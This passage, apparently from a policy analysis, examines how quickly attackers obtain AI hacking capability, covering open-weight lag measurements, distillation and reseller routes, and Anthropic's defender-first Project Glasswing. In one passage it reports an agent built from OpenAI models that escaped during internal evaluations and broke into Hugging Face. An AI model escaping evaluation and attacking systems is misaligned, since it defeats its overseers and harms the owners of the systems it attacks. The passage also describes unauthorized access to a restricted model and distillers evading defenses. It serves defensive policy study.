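Commey assumes that the two groups' waits are independent, but one event often ends both, as when Moonshot published the Kimi K3 weights for everybody on the same day. Both propositions still hold, because each formula uses only one group's waiting time. The assumption does affect how long attackers have the capability while defenders lack it. That period averages about ten months with independent waits at Commey's rates, but under seven if a rival's open release supplies 0.50 of each group's rate and reaches both at once, as in the invented split. In Commey's full model a large gap does disproportionate damage, so treating the waits as independent makes controlled access look somewhat worse than it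 should.

Another simplification in the model is that an actor either has an adequate substitute or has none, whereas real substitutes vary a great deal. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) identified 17 services that resell access to restricted models and tested eight models through three of them, 24 combinations in all, to see whether the buyer got the model advertised. In 45.83% of the tests, the answers did not match the fingerprint of that model. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through the resellers. Someone who pays a reseller for a powerful hacking model may well get a weak one.

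Distillation has a similar limit. It can preserve selected skills but cannot reproduce a leading model's full capabilities, according to *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, a Reuters report in The Straits Times that drew on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents.

Weak substitutes matter most when one side relies on them more. If adversaries' substitutes were worth 80% of the real model and defenders' were worth 100%, release would add 0.51 to adversaries and 0.50 to defenders at one year, so adversaries would gain slightly more instead of defenders. If both groups relied on the same imperfect open models, defenders would still gain more. The first case is a serious possibility because resold and distilled access are mostly adversaries' routes.

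A constant rate is hard to defend for a route with several steps. Distillation has two, collecting the answers and then training on them. If each step has its own constant rate and takes six months on average, only about 9% of attempts finish within three months, compared with 22% for a single constant-rate wait with the same one-year average. Commey's assumption therefore probably overstates how many adversaries find a substitute early, and undervalues short delays.

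Rates also change when developers respond. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that the amount of data distillers harvest fell by around 90 to 99%. Less harvested data doesn't translate directly into a lower substitution rate. But if the distillation route in the invented split shrank by 90%, from 0.30 to 0.03, the adversaries' total would drop to 0.68, just below the defenders' 0.70, and the first proposition would give the opposite answer.

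That reversal could easily disappear if the distillers moved elsewhere. IBTimes UK passes on reports from anonymous sources that DeepSeek and Moonshot turned to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra after Anthropic tightened its defenses. Nobody has published technical records confirming this. The US agencies do describe companies that switch automatically to another access route when a provider blocks one. Adversaries would need to recover only a tenth of the lost rate to be ahead again. Commey's sum treats the routes as independent, so it doesn't account for effort moving between them. A developer that closes one route and subtracts its whole rate will overstate the resulting delay.

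Commey also assumes that groups keep a substitute once they have it. This is reasonable for a downloaded copy but less so for resold or leaked access, which depends on a server that someone else controls. Four of the 17 resellers that Zhang and colleagues identified had closed by the time they wrote, and the group that got into Mythos Preview was using it on infrastructure that Anthropic could, in principle, lock. For resold or leaked access, the figure of 2.09 discounted years therefore overstates how long adversaries would have access.

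Finally, the calculation treats each group as a single actor. Suppose ten separate state agencies are each looking for a substitute, and each finds one at a rate of 0.95 per year. Each agency's average wait is still 1.05 years, but the first success comes after an average of about 38 days. That one agency could attack a hospital network, whereas the first hospital to get the capability would protect mainly itself. For a capability that a single attacker could use to do great damage, the relevant figure is the wait until the first adversary succeeds, not the average adversary's wait.

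## How soon do freely downloadable models catch up with restricted ones?

A rival's open release is the only route to a substitute for a restricted model that outsiders regularly time. Developers announce their releases, unlike thieves and distillers, and testers can give open and closed models the same tasks. Testers usually report a release-date lag, which is the number of months between the release of an open-weight model and that of the earliest closed model that scored as well. Published lags since 2025 range from three to ten months.

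### Single skills and whole attacks

In July 2026 AISI published its first comparison of this kind. It gave each model five attempts at each of 70 narrow tasks, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. A narrow task covers one skill, such as cryptography or reverse engineering (working out what a program does without its source code). Eighteen of the tasks suit someone with a technical background and little security experience, eight suit a specialist with more than ten years' experience, and the rest lie in between.

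GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well at every level of difficulty as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese open-weight model, matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older.

AISI also runs cyber ranges, simulated networks in which a model must carry out a full attack. One of them, "The Last Ones", has about 20 machines and a 32-step attack path that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which is nearly seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months before it and was already behind the best closed models at the time. V4 Pro therefore lags by more than seven months on this range, and AISI's summary figure of four to seven months describes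 only GLM-5.2.

AISI puts less weight on the ranges because it has fewer of them and because a model that stalls may either lack the hacking skill for the next step or have lost track of a long plan. Which figure matters depends on the user, since the narrow tasks roughly measure what a maintainer needs to find bugs, while the ranges are closer to what an attacker needs to take over a company.

Both lags are shorter than the six to ten months AISI had measured internally for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI warns against extending the trend because the comparison covers closed models only up to February 2026. Two months later, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had seen.

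The open models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. On the tasks that both models in a pair always solved, Opus 4.6 cost $15.17 per task against $6.12 for GLM-5.2, and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 against $0.28 for V4 Pro. AISI used other hosts for the open models, so actual costs may differ. An opportunistic adversary may care more about these prices than about a few months of lag. About 70 range runs with V4 Pro cost as much as one with Opus, but the extra runs help little if the model keeps stalling at the same step.

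### General skill and hacking skill

Epoch AI measures general ability with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many capability tests into one score. In October 2025, it estimated that open models were about three months behind closed ones on average. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found a slightly larger gap since January 2026. The general lag grew slightly while the cyber lag measured by AISI was shrinking.

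Epoch AI also expresses the 2026 gap as eight index points, about the distance between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so converting the points into time at OpenAI's pace would give twice the four-month lag. The position of a single model is also uncertain. Epoch AI scores Kimi K2.6, which Moonshot released in April 2026, at 151.6, with a confidence interval from 148.4 to 159.3. That interval includes both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, which came out three days after K2.6. On this evidence, K2.6 could have been level with the best closed models or as much as eight months behind them, so the average over several models is a better guide.

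The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing center, found a different pattern. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates the model equal to GPT-5.2, which was six months older, in overall ability, and equal to Opus 4.6, which was four months older, in hacking ability. CAISI estimated a longer lag for DeepSeek V4 Pro, at about eight months. To compare models that took different tests, CAISI uses item response theory, a statistical method that estimates task difficulty and model skill together.

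So GLM-5.2 was closer to the frontier in hacking than overall, the reverse of what Epoch AI's averages would suggest. Some of the difference is probably specific to GLM-5.2, which CAISI judged the strongest open model for coding. CAISI counts hacking as part of coding. The lag in one field is also a poor guide to the lag in another.

The choice of tasks can also hide a lag. On one public set of competition mathematics problems, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%, both too close to the maximum for the test to show much difference between them. On CAISI's private test of translating command-line programs into other programming languages, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, Opus 4.8 60.7% and Mythos Preview 80.1%. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2's coding ability as roughly between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, which would imply a lag of two months at most. But CAISI found it significantly below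 the older Opus 4.6 on a software test whose answers could not have been in the training data.

An open model can lead on a narrow skill. SC Media's *More Mythos-like models are coming* describes a test by the security company Semgrep on a common web flaw, where an application fails to check whether a user may see the record they request. The open model GLM-5.2 scored 39% on a measure that penalizes both missed flaws and false alarms, while the best Claude model scored 37%. Semgrep's co-founder, Drew Dennison, added that finding flaws was never the main attraction of Mythos Preview. He said in July, referring to turning flaws into working exploits, "Nothing open-weight is close to that."

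The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* summarizes a study by Lyptus Research, which used 291 hacking tasks and the help of ten professional security experts. Lyptus measured the length of task, in human working time, that a model succeeds at in half of its attempts, and found open models about 5.7 months behind restricted ones. That length has also doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, so open models could manage tasks about half as long.

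GPT-5.3-Codex reached 3.1 hours with two million tokens per task and 10.5 hours with ten million, an improvement equal to about ten months of progress at the rate Lyptus measured. If open models gain as much from extra tokens, an attacker could make up a six-month lag by spending more, and V4 Pro's low prices would make that easily affordable. Raising the token budget for every model makes less difference to the lag. When AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task and used its full set of 96 tasks, each open model still matched the same closed models.

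### Four months or seven for the same model

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 and, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), held back the weights for two weeks to strengthen its safety controls. The model's lag behind restricted models is therefore two weeks longer if measured to the download date rather than the announcement.

The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* reports that CAISI estimated the model trailed leading US systems by around four months. Epoch AI's October estimate was longer. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* puts GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind the best closed models on an index made up only of hacking tests.

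A lag of four months from August goes back to April, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A lag of six or seven months goes back to roughly February, when Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex came out. The two estimates may therefore reflect a fairly small disagreement about GLM-5.3's score. Lags measured around a jump like April's are unstable. If a model scores just below Mythos Preview, a tester matches it with the best model from before the jump, and the lag grows by two months or more.

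Anthropic's own tests support the shorter figure. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts, compared with 14% for Mythos. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that models as capable as Mythos Preview "have now arrived". Anthropic had expected many other companies to match Mythos Preview within six to twelve months, and by this account one did so in under five. Anthropic could be biased in either direction, because it has a commercial reason to appear further ahead of Z.ai, its competitor, and a policy reason to raise the alarm.

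The security firm Irregular, which ran longer simulated attacks, found a larger gap. GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once, while OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a different set.

| Tester and date | Open model | What the tasks covered | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | Releases from January to September | Hacking | 6 to 10 |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Best open models | General ability | About 3 |
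| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Best open models since January | General ability | 4 |
| Lyptus Research, 2026 | Open models as a group | Hacking | 5.7 |
| CAISI, 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's own evaluation | About 8 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Narrow hacking tasks | 4 |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks | Just under 7 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | General ability | 6 |
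| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The table gives no clear sign that the gap is closing. AISI's figures decreased from 2025 to mid-2026, but Epoch AI's general figure rose. Most of the other estimates lie between the two hacking estimates for GLM-5.3.

All these lags compare models at an equal score. Comparing an open model with the newest closed model on the same day can make it look much further behind. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) makes this second kind of comparison and gives no figure in months. On The Last Ones, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, ahead of GLM-5.2's step 11 but far behind the 28.5 steps of the strongest US models. On ExploitBench, a set of 41 real vulnerabilities in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, K3 never managed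 to run its own code on the target, while the strongest models did so on an average of 20 of the 41.

However, K3 also completed the whole range in one of its ten runs. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in April, so K3 was less than four months behind if a single success counts. An attacker who can keep trying may need only one success, though this is easier on the range than on a real network because the range has no active defenders and failed attempts have no consequences. The testers called the assessment preliminary, and their estimate of K3's overall hacking skill rests on ExploitBench alone.

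### What the closed models have done since

The next open models have a large gap to close on FrontierCyber, Irregular's test of whether models can find and exploit unknown vulnerabilities in real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports no verified solves for K3. Its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra scored 63% on the easy challenges and 39% on the hard ones, up from 14% and 17% for OpenAI's previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither OpenAI model solved any challenges in the hardest group, Elite.

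On 1 December 2026 AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, had solved its hardest cyber range, Zero Energy. AISI had spent five months building this simulated company network with the security firm SpecterOps, without planting a route to the goal, and had expected no public model to finish it in 2026. The models had to recover the stored hash (a scrambled form) of an administrator's password, which would give them control of the company's research systems. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion. GPT-5.6 Sol, from July, failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

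Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes the test's limits. No human or AI team was responding to the attack, one important Windows protection was off, and the network was small, with no cloud services or real users. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach internal systems that they should have had to break into. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, which matters for judging today's hosted product but much less for judging an open model of the same ability, because its users can remove the safeguards themselves.

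OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. If the lag stays between four and seven months, an open model should reach the same level between mid-March and mid-June 2027. Peter Haigh, deputy technology chief of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, expects open-weight models to reach that level during 2027, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

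A chip shortage could make downloadable models take longer to catch up. Transformer's *DeepSeek's boss made the case for export controls* reports that Liang Wenfeng, who runs DeepSeek, told investors that training a frontier model would take 200,000 of Huawei's newest chips and that Huawei could supply 16,000. Liang expected the shortage to last at least three years. Open-model developers kept up through the first eight months of 2026 under much the same shortage, so it seems more likely to lengthen the lag than to stop them from catching up.

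Tighter controls on distillation could also slow downloadable models, but it is unclear by how much, because nobody outside Moonshot knows how much of K3's ability came from other companies' models. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weakness at exploits. That would make sense if hosted models refuse to write exploits, because their answers would then contain few to learn from.

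### Access that release dates miss

The wait in Commey's model is the time until a particular actor gains access, which can be longer or shorter than the lag between two products' release dates.

The lag is longer if it is measured from when the capability first exists, as in Commey's model, because developers use and test their models before releasing them. According to Transformer, the agent that broke into Hugging Face in July came from OpenAI models that had escaped during internal evaluations. Developers of open models also have them in-house before release, which can shorten the lag for an adversary with early access. Z.ai had a finished GLM-5.3 at least two weeks before the public did, and a state agency with influence over the company could in principle have used it then.

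Theft, resold accounts and leaks shorten the wait almost only for adversaries. The group that got into Mythos Preview hardly waited at all. When a developer distills a closed model and publishes the result, the lag between release dates already includes the time saved, so adding a separate distillation rate would count it twice. Distillation makes an adversary's wait shorter than that lag only when the distilled model is kept private.

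People without servers wait longer for downloadable models to catch up. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best AI systems within a year. So someone with only a desktop computer, who doesn't rent chips or pay a host, may wait up to a year for performance that an organization with a server gets in four to seven months.

Skill affects attackers and defenders differently. Dennison said that the biggest differences in Semgrep's tests came from the software around the model, which can direct it to the exposed parts of a program instead of just telling it to find bugs. AISI made no special effort to tune the open models it tested and thinks it slightly underestimated them. A skilled team on either side can therefore get more out of an older open model than the tests show, and it waits less time than the lag. A hospital whose one IT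 administrator has never run a model waits longer than the lag.

### Reading a lag as a rate

If a lag is treated as an average wait, the yearly substitution rate λ in Commey's model is 12 divided by the lag in months. A four-month lag gives λ = 3, and a seven-month lag gives about 1.7. Commey's rate of 0.95 for sophisticated adversaries corresponds to an average wait of 12.6 months, which is longer than any lag in the table.

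The conversion is rough because published models don't arrive at a constant rate. The next table shows the share of actors still waiting under each assumption.

| Assumption | Still waiting after 3 months | Still waiting after 1 year |
|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, λ = 3 (4 months on average) | 47% | 5% |
| Constant rate, λ = 1.7 (7 months on average) | 65% | 18% |
| Constant rate, λ = 0.95 (12.6 months on average) | 79% | 39% |
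| Open model published after exactly 4 months | 100% | 0% |

A constant rate of λ = 3 gives a 22% chance of a substitute in the first month, though no published average lag is shorter than three months. As with distillation, the constant rate therefore undervalues a short delay. It also leaves a few actors waiting after a year, when anyone who could run the new open model would have had it for months. Total time with the capability hardly changes, however. At Commey's discount rate, getting a substitute after exactly four months gives 2.54 discounted years with the capability, and a constant-rate wait with the same average gives 2.56.

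Commey's argument depends more on attackers and defenders getting a published model on the same date than on the shape of the curve. The invented split of routes in the previous section gave a rival's open release a rate of 0.50 a year for each group. Raising that rate to 3 and leaving the other routes unchanged brings the totals to 3.45 for sophisticated adversaries and 3.20 for defenders. Adversaries still find substitutes sooner, but their average lead shrinks from four and a half months to about eight days. At a rate of 1.7, the lead is about three weeks. These figures leave out the time a hospital needs to get the model running, as do lags measured between release dates.

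A rate as low as 0.95 could be right for some capabilities. No open model has yet done what the GPT-6 models did on Zero Energy, and a lag measured on ordinary improvements may not hold after a jump of that size. For hacking skills at the level of early 2026, though, the measurements suggest a rate two or three times as high, before counting theft or other private routes. A rate near 0.95 fits someone limited to a single consumer graphics card better than the well-funded adversaries Commey assigns it to.

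## When does giving defenders the model first produce a head start?

A software company that receives a powerful model early still has to find its flaws, fix them and get customers to install the fixes. A defender-first window produces a head start only if selected defenders finish that work before an adversary finds a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. Commey writes the condition as

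T_P < min(T_S, τ)

where T_P is the time at which selected defenders have working protection in place, T_S is the time at which sophisticated adversaries find a substitute, and τ is the length of the window.

### The odds of finishing first

Commey assumes that selected defenders finish at a constant deployment rate μ, so they need 1/μ years on average. The chance that they finish in a short interval dt around time t is μe^(−μt) dt. The chance that the adversary is still waiting at that moment is e^(−λt), where λ is the adversary's substitution rate. A head start requires both, so the two chances multiply, and adding up the products over the whole window gives Commey's Proposition 5:

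P(head start) = ∫₀^τ μe^(−μt) × e^(−λt) dt = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The term in the last bracket rises from zero toward one as the window gets longer. The fraction in front of it, μ/(μ + λ), is the chance that defenders would finish first if the developer never published the weights. The product of the two cannot exceed this fraction, however long the window is.

The ceiling depends only on the ratio of the two rates, so halving the adversary's rate raises it as much as doubling the defenders' rate. If the rates are equal, the ceiling is 50%. For a ceiling of 90%, defenders have to be nine times as fast as the adversary. If the adversary waits four months on average, defenders have to find, fix and install everything in about two weeks.

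In Commey's own example, defenders need two years on average (μ = 0.5) and adversaries need three months (λ = 4). A one-year window then gives defenders a head start with probability 0.11, and the maximum probability is one in nine.

The other rows of the table use Commey's baseline deployment rate of 2.5 per year, which means defenders take just under five months on average to deploy. The adversary rate of 0.95 is also Commey's, while a rate of 3 corresponds to the four-month lag that several testers have measured between closed and open models. In the last row, every adversary gets a substitute after exactly four months. Commey gives only the one-year and no-end-date figures in the first row. The other figures are new calculations that use the same assumptions about defenders.

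| Deployment rate μ | Adversary's wait | 3-month window | 6-month window | 1-year window | No end date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Constant rate, λ = 4 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 2.5 | Constant rate, λ = 0.95 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.72 |
| 2.5 | Constant rate, λ = 3 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 2.5 | Exactly four months | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 |

With Commey's substitution rate, a one-year window probably works. With the measured lag it fails slightly more often than it succeeds.

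The last two rows have the same average wait but differ by 0.12 at one year, because only the fixed wait guarantees defenders four months before adversaries gain access. An adversary who has to wait for the next open model is closer to the fixed case, and one who can steal or rent access is closer to the constant rate. In the fixed case, closing the window a month early cuts the chance from 0.57 to 0.46, and extending it past four months doesn't raise the chance.

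These figures describe one representative deployment. If ten organizations each work independently at a rate of 2.5 against an adversary with a rate of 3, the chance that all ten finish first is only about 6%, even with no end date. An attacker who needs only one way in will usually find an organization that has not finished. Commey acknowledges that the formula leaves out uneven rollout, fixes that do not work and leaks from the selected defenders.

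### What Project Glasswing's partners found

The largest trial of early access so far is Anthropic's Project Glasswing. Its launch page of 7 April, *Project Glasswing* (2026), names eleven outside partners, including Apple, Cisco, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation and Microsoft. Anthropic also gave Claude Mythos Preview to over 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. It promised up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

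Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026) is the fullest account published by any participant. Mozilla reports that the Firefox 150 release fixed 271 bugs that the model had found, of which it rated 180 high in severity, 80 moderate and 11 low. Across all its April releases, Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs, compared with 20 to 30 a month during 2025, and more than 100 people contributed code.

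Firefox has several layers of defense, and a real attack usually has to chain several bugs together, so an attacker could not necessarily have used a highly rated bug alone. Mozilla generally doesn't build exploits to see which bugs are usable, because it would rather spend the time finding and fixing more bugs.

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May reports that about 50 partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. Cloudflare, which carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. The most important number for Proposition 5 is how many of the 10,000 the partners had fixed. The update doesn't give that total, and for most partners it offers only indirect signs, such as a Palo Alto Networks release with more than five times the usual number of patches.

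### What maintainers fixed

Anthropic has published fix counts for a different group, open-source maintainers, many of them volunteers who were never Glasswing partners. It scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself and reported the flaws to them. Anthropic (2026) tracks this work on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*, a mailing-list post by Coopersmith (2026), includes an early snapshot.

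| Dashboard count | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
| Patched, to Anthropic's knowledge | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reports patched | 6% | 12% |

The models had produced 37,966 candidate vulnerabilities by November, so Anthropic had reported fewer than one in seven. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and confirmed 94% of those as real.

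Anthropic reports that high- or critical-severity bugs take two weeks to patch on average, but that average probably covers only the bugs that maintainers had already patched. As of the same date, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 such bugs that Anthropic had reported. That number would be surprisingly low if two weeks were typical of all 530, unless most of them had been reported very recently.

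The dashboard counts suggest a deployment rate of roughly 0.4 a year, less than a sixth of Commey's baseline. Between 22 May and 2 November (0.45 years), Anthropic sent about 21 new reports a day and maintainers patched about three a day, 532 in total. The number of unpatched reports grew from about 1,500 to 4,500, averaging about 3,000. Dividing the 532 patches by that average and by 0.45 years gives the rate.

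The estimate is probably too low. Anthropic thinks it misses some patches that maintainers ship without an advisory. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports that Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used download tool curl, had assessed 34 of the 45 reports he received. He judged that 19 were not vulnerabilities and that six were of low severity. If half of the reports were worthless, the rate for the remainder would be about 0.9 a year. Against an adversary with a rate of 3, rates of 0.4 and 0.9 give ceilings of 0.12 and 0.23.

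VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) reaches a harsher verdict and reports fewer fixes, 217. The security company counted entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger, which holds 7,349 of the findings. The dashboard's count of 629 covers all the reports, and the ledger reveals details of a flaw only when its disclosure window closes, so the ledger probably trails the dashboard. Either count is a small fraction of the flaws found.

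Companies that own their code have patched it much faster than open-source maintainers have patched theirs. Anthropic reports that business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a public model, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks, and it attributes the speed largely to enterprises fixing their own code. The volunteers who maintain open-source projects have to coordinate with whoever reported the bug, and some asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to design patches.

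### From patch to protection

Many users are slow to install patches. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that 45% of the IT management companies surveyed by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, took more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems. If companies finish patching at a constant rate, this implies a rate of about 3.2 a year, or an average of nearly four months per patch.

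Adding two weeks for a quick fix brings the total to a little over four months, close to the 4.8 months in Commey's baseline. That baseline therefore looks reasonable for a well-staffed company with customers like those in the survey, but much too fast for software that volunteers maintain.

Publishing a patch also starts a new race between defenders installing it and attackers comparing the old and new code to find the flaw. Two critical vulnerabilities in PHP, the language behind up to 70% of websites, show how fast that race can be. OpenAI and its partners coordinated a response in private for two months before the PHP developers published fixes on 21 October 2026, according to MeriTalk's *CISA Urges Immediate Patching of Critical PHP Flaws*. A researcher using GPT-5.6 Sol had found one of the flaws and the security company Wiz independently found both, so at least two parties knew about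 that flaw before the public did.

ITPro's *CISA urges federal agencies to patch after PHP exploits observed* quotes Cloudflare's chief executive, who reported thousands of attempts to exploit the flaws in the hours before the public announcement and hundreds of thousands within two hours after it. Even so, MeriTalk's *CISA Sets Oct. 29 Deadline for Federal Agencies to Fix Critical PHP Flaws* reports that the security company CrowdStrike had seen no successful attack by 23 October. CrowdStrike's explanation is that attackers have to adapt an exploit to each target's version and setup. The two months of preparation may also have helped, since OpenAI's partners had used them to test and prepare protections. Defenders in the PHP case had early notice of two flaws, not early access to a model, but either advantage shrinks on the day of publication unless users have protection ready.

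### How long the Glasswing window lasted

Many partners had used Mythos Preview for several weeks before the April launch. Anthropic set no end date and did not plan to make the model generally available, so the window lasted until other models caught up. That date depends on which attackers one considers.

In April, OpenAI released GPT-5.5, the other model behind that month's jump in hacking skill, but attackers could use it only through a service that OpenAI controls. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June, also with safeguards. Neither release ended defenders' head start over attackers whom such controls stop.

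The first comparable model that anyone could use without approval was probably GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai released in the last days of August, about 20 weeks after the launch. If Epoch AI's longer estimate of that model's lag is right, defenders still had a head start then.

Twenty weeks is almost exactly the average deployment time in Commey's baseline. At that rate, a selected defender would have had about a 62% chance of finishing within 20 weeks if no adversary got in sooner. The open-source projects were far behind that. On 8 September, days after the GLM-5.3 weights came out, VulnCheck noted 421 patched findings on Anthropic's dashboard, out of about 26,000 candidates.

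It is hard to tell from attack records whether defenders' early access helped. VulnCheck tracked 442 published vulnerabilities that researchers credit to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited two of them. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck thinks this suggests that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But defenders may have patched the flaws before attackers learned of them, or the flaws may have been hard to use. Nobody has compared them with similar flaws that went unreported.

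### Leaks from the selected group

The model can leak through anyone with early access. An unauthorized group had reportedly been using Mythos Preview since its release, so T_S was practically zero and the partners had no head start against it. One of the group's members worked for an Anthropic contractor, so a shorter list of partners would probably not have kept them out.

A hosted window is safer against leaks than one in which partners receive the weights, since the developer can shut off a leaked account.

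In Proposition 5, a leak gives the adversary another route to a substitute, so it adds to λ. Suppose each recipient leaks usable access to an adversary at a rate of 1% a year, a number invented for illustration. With Commey's baseline rates and no leaks, the ceiling is 0.72. Fifty recipients would add 0.5 to λ and lower the ceiling to 0.63, and two hundred would add 2 and lower it to 0.46.

A larger group of recipients can also protect more systems. If each recipient protects an equal share, 200 recipients with a ceiling of 0.46 protect almost three times as much, on average, as 50 with a ceiling of 0.63. But the first recipients protect more than later ones, because a developer starts with the makers of the most widely used software. A leak also gives an adversary a model to use against everyone, including organizations that were not selected.

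### Did the partners have anything attackers lacked?

A head start also requires that the withheld model do something public models cannot. The security technologist Bruce Schneier writes in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* that it is "just not true" that Mythos is better than other models at finding software vulnerabilities. If he is right, adversaries already had an adequate substitute, and early access could not have given defenders a head start in finding bugs, however long it lasted.

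Firefox is the usual counterexample. *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Mozilla's statement that work with Claude Opus 4.6, a public model, led to 22 security fixes in Firefox 148, and that work with Mythos Preview led to 271 two versions later. The comparison overstates the difference between the two models, because Mozilla also changed its method between those versions. It built a system that runs many searches in parallel, each aimed at one file, and requires the model to confirm each suspected bug with a test case that triggers it. Mozilla credits the rise in useful reports to both better models and better techniques, and it had already found many unknown flaws by running Opus 4.6 in the new system.

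Anthropic concedes in its May update that many public models can find large numbers of vulnerabilities, and claims an advantage for Mythos Preview only in finding the most sophisticated ones and in exploiting them. Semgrep's findings fit this account, since open models were competitive at spotting a common web flaw but not at building exploits.

The early-access window probably gave partners little that attackers lacked for finding ordinary bugs, apart from free credits and a reason to start. The case that it gave them a head start in producing working exploits is stronger. Whether that protected anyone depends on whether partners fixed the sophisticated flaws first, and Anthropic's totals do not separate those flaws from the rest.

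### A government clearinghouse for the backlog

The US government has tried to speed up defenders' work. On 14 July 2026 the White House (2026) launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse that collects reports of software vulnerabilities and coordinates their repair. The Treasury, the Pentagon and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) run it, and companies take part voluntarily.

According to Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*, Gold Eagle is meant to take in reports that AI tools generate, check that they are real, remove duplicates, and pass them to software makers and system operators through a disclosure platform at Carnegie Mellon University. A senior official quoted in Gold's *White House launches AI cybersecurity clearinghouse* (2026) says that a team of industry and government engineers will also help fix the flaws.

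These steps target real bottlenecks. Anthropic said in October that it was held back by its capacity to validate findings by hand, and VulnCheck counted 1,654 duplicates in the ledger. In Commey's terms, Gold Eagle could raise μ and therefore the ceiling, which extending a window cannot do.

There is no sign yet of whether it has. Commey notes that the launch announcement contained no figures for repair times or harm avoided, and later news coverage has not supplied any. SecurityWeek pointed out that the White House had not named the participants or the AI models in use, or explained how the program ranks flaws. Geller (2026), in *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, found experts who thought the government's promises were overblown but expected some help in deciding what to patch first.

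The June executive order behind Gold Eagle also calls for a system in which AI companies submit advanced models for government review up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive them. If rivals kept working during a full 30-day review, the selected defenders would have a month less. With a fixed four-month wait, the review would lower the chance of a head start from 0.57 to about 0.46.

### A small group or a large one

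Anthropic argues for starting with a small group of partners because everyone else's software depends on their code. A fix in an operating system or a browser also protects a hospital outside Glasswing. In May Anthropic also argued that no company had safeguards strong enough to stop misuse of such a model, so every additional user was a risk.

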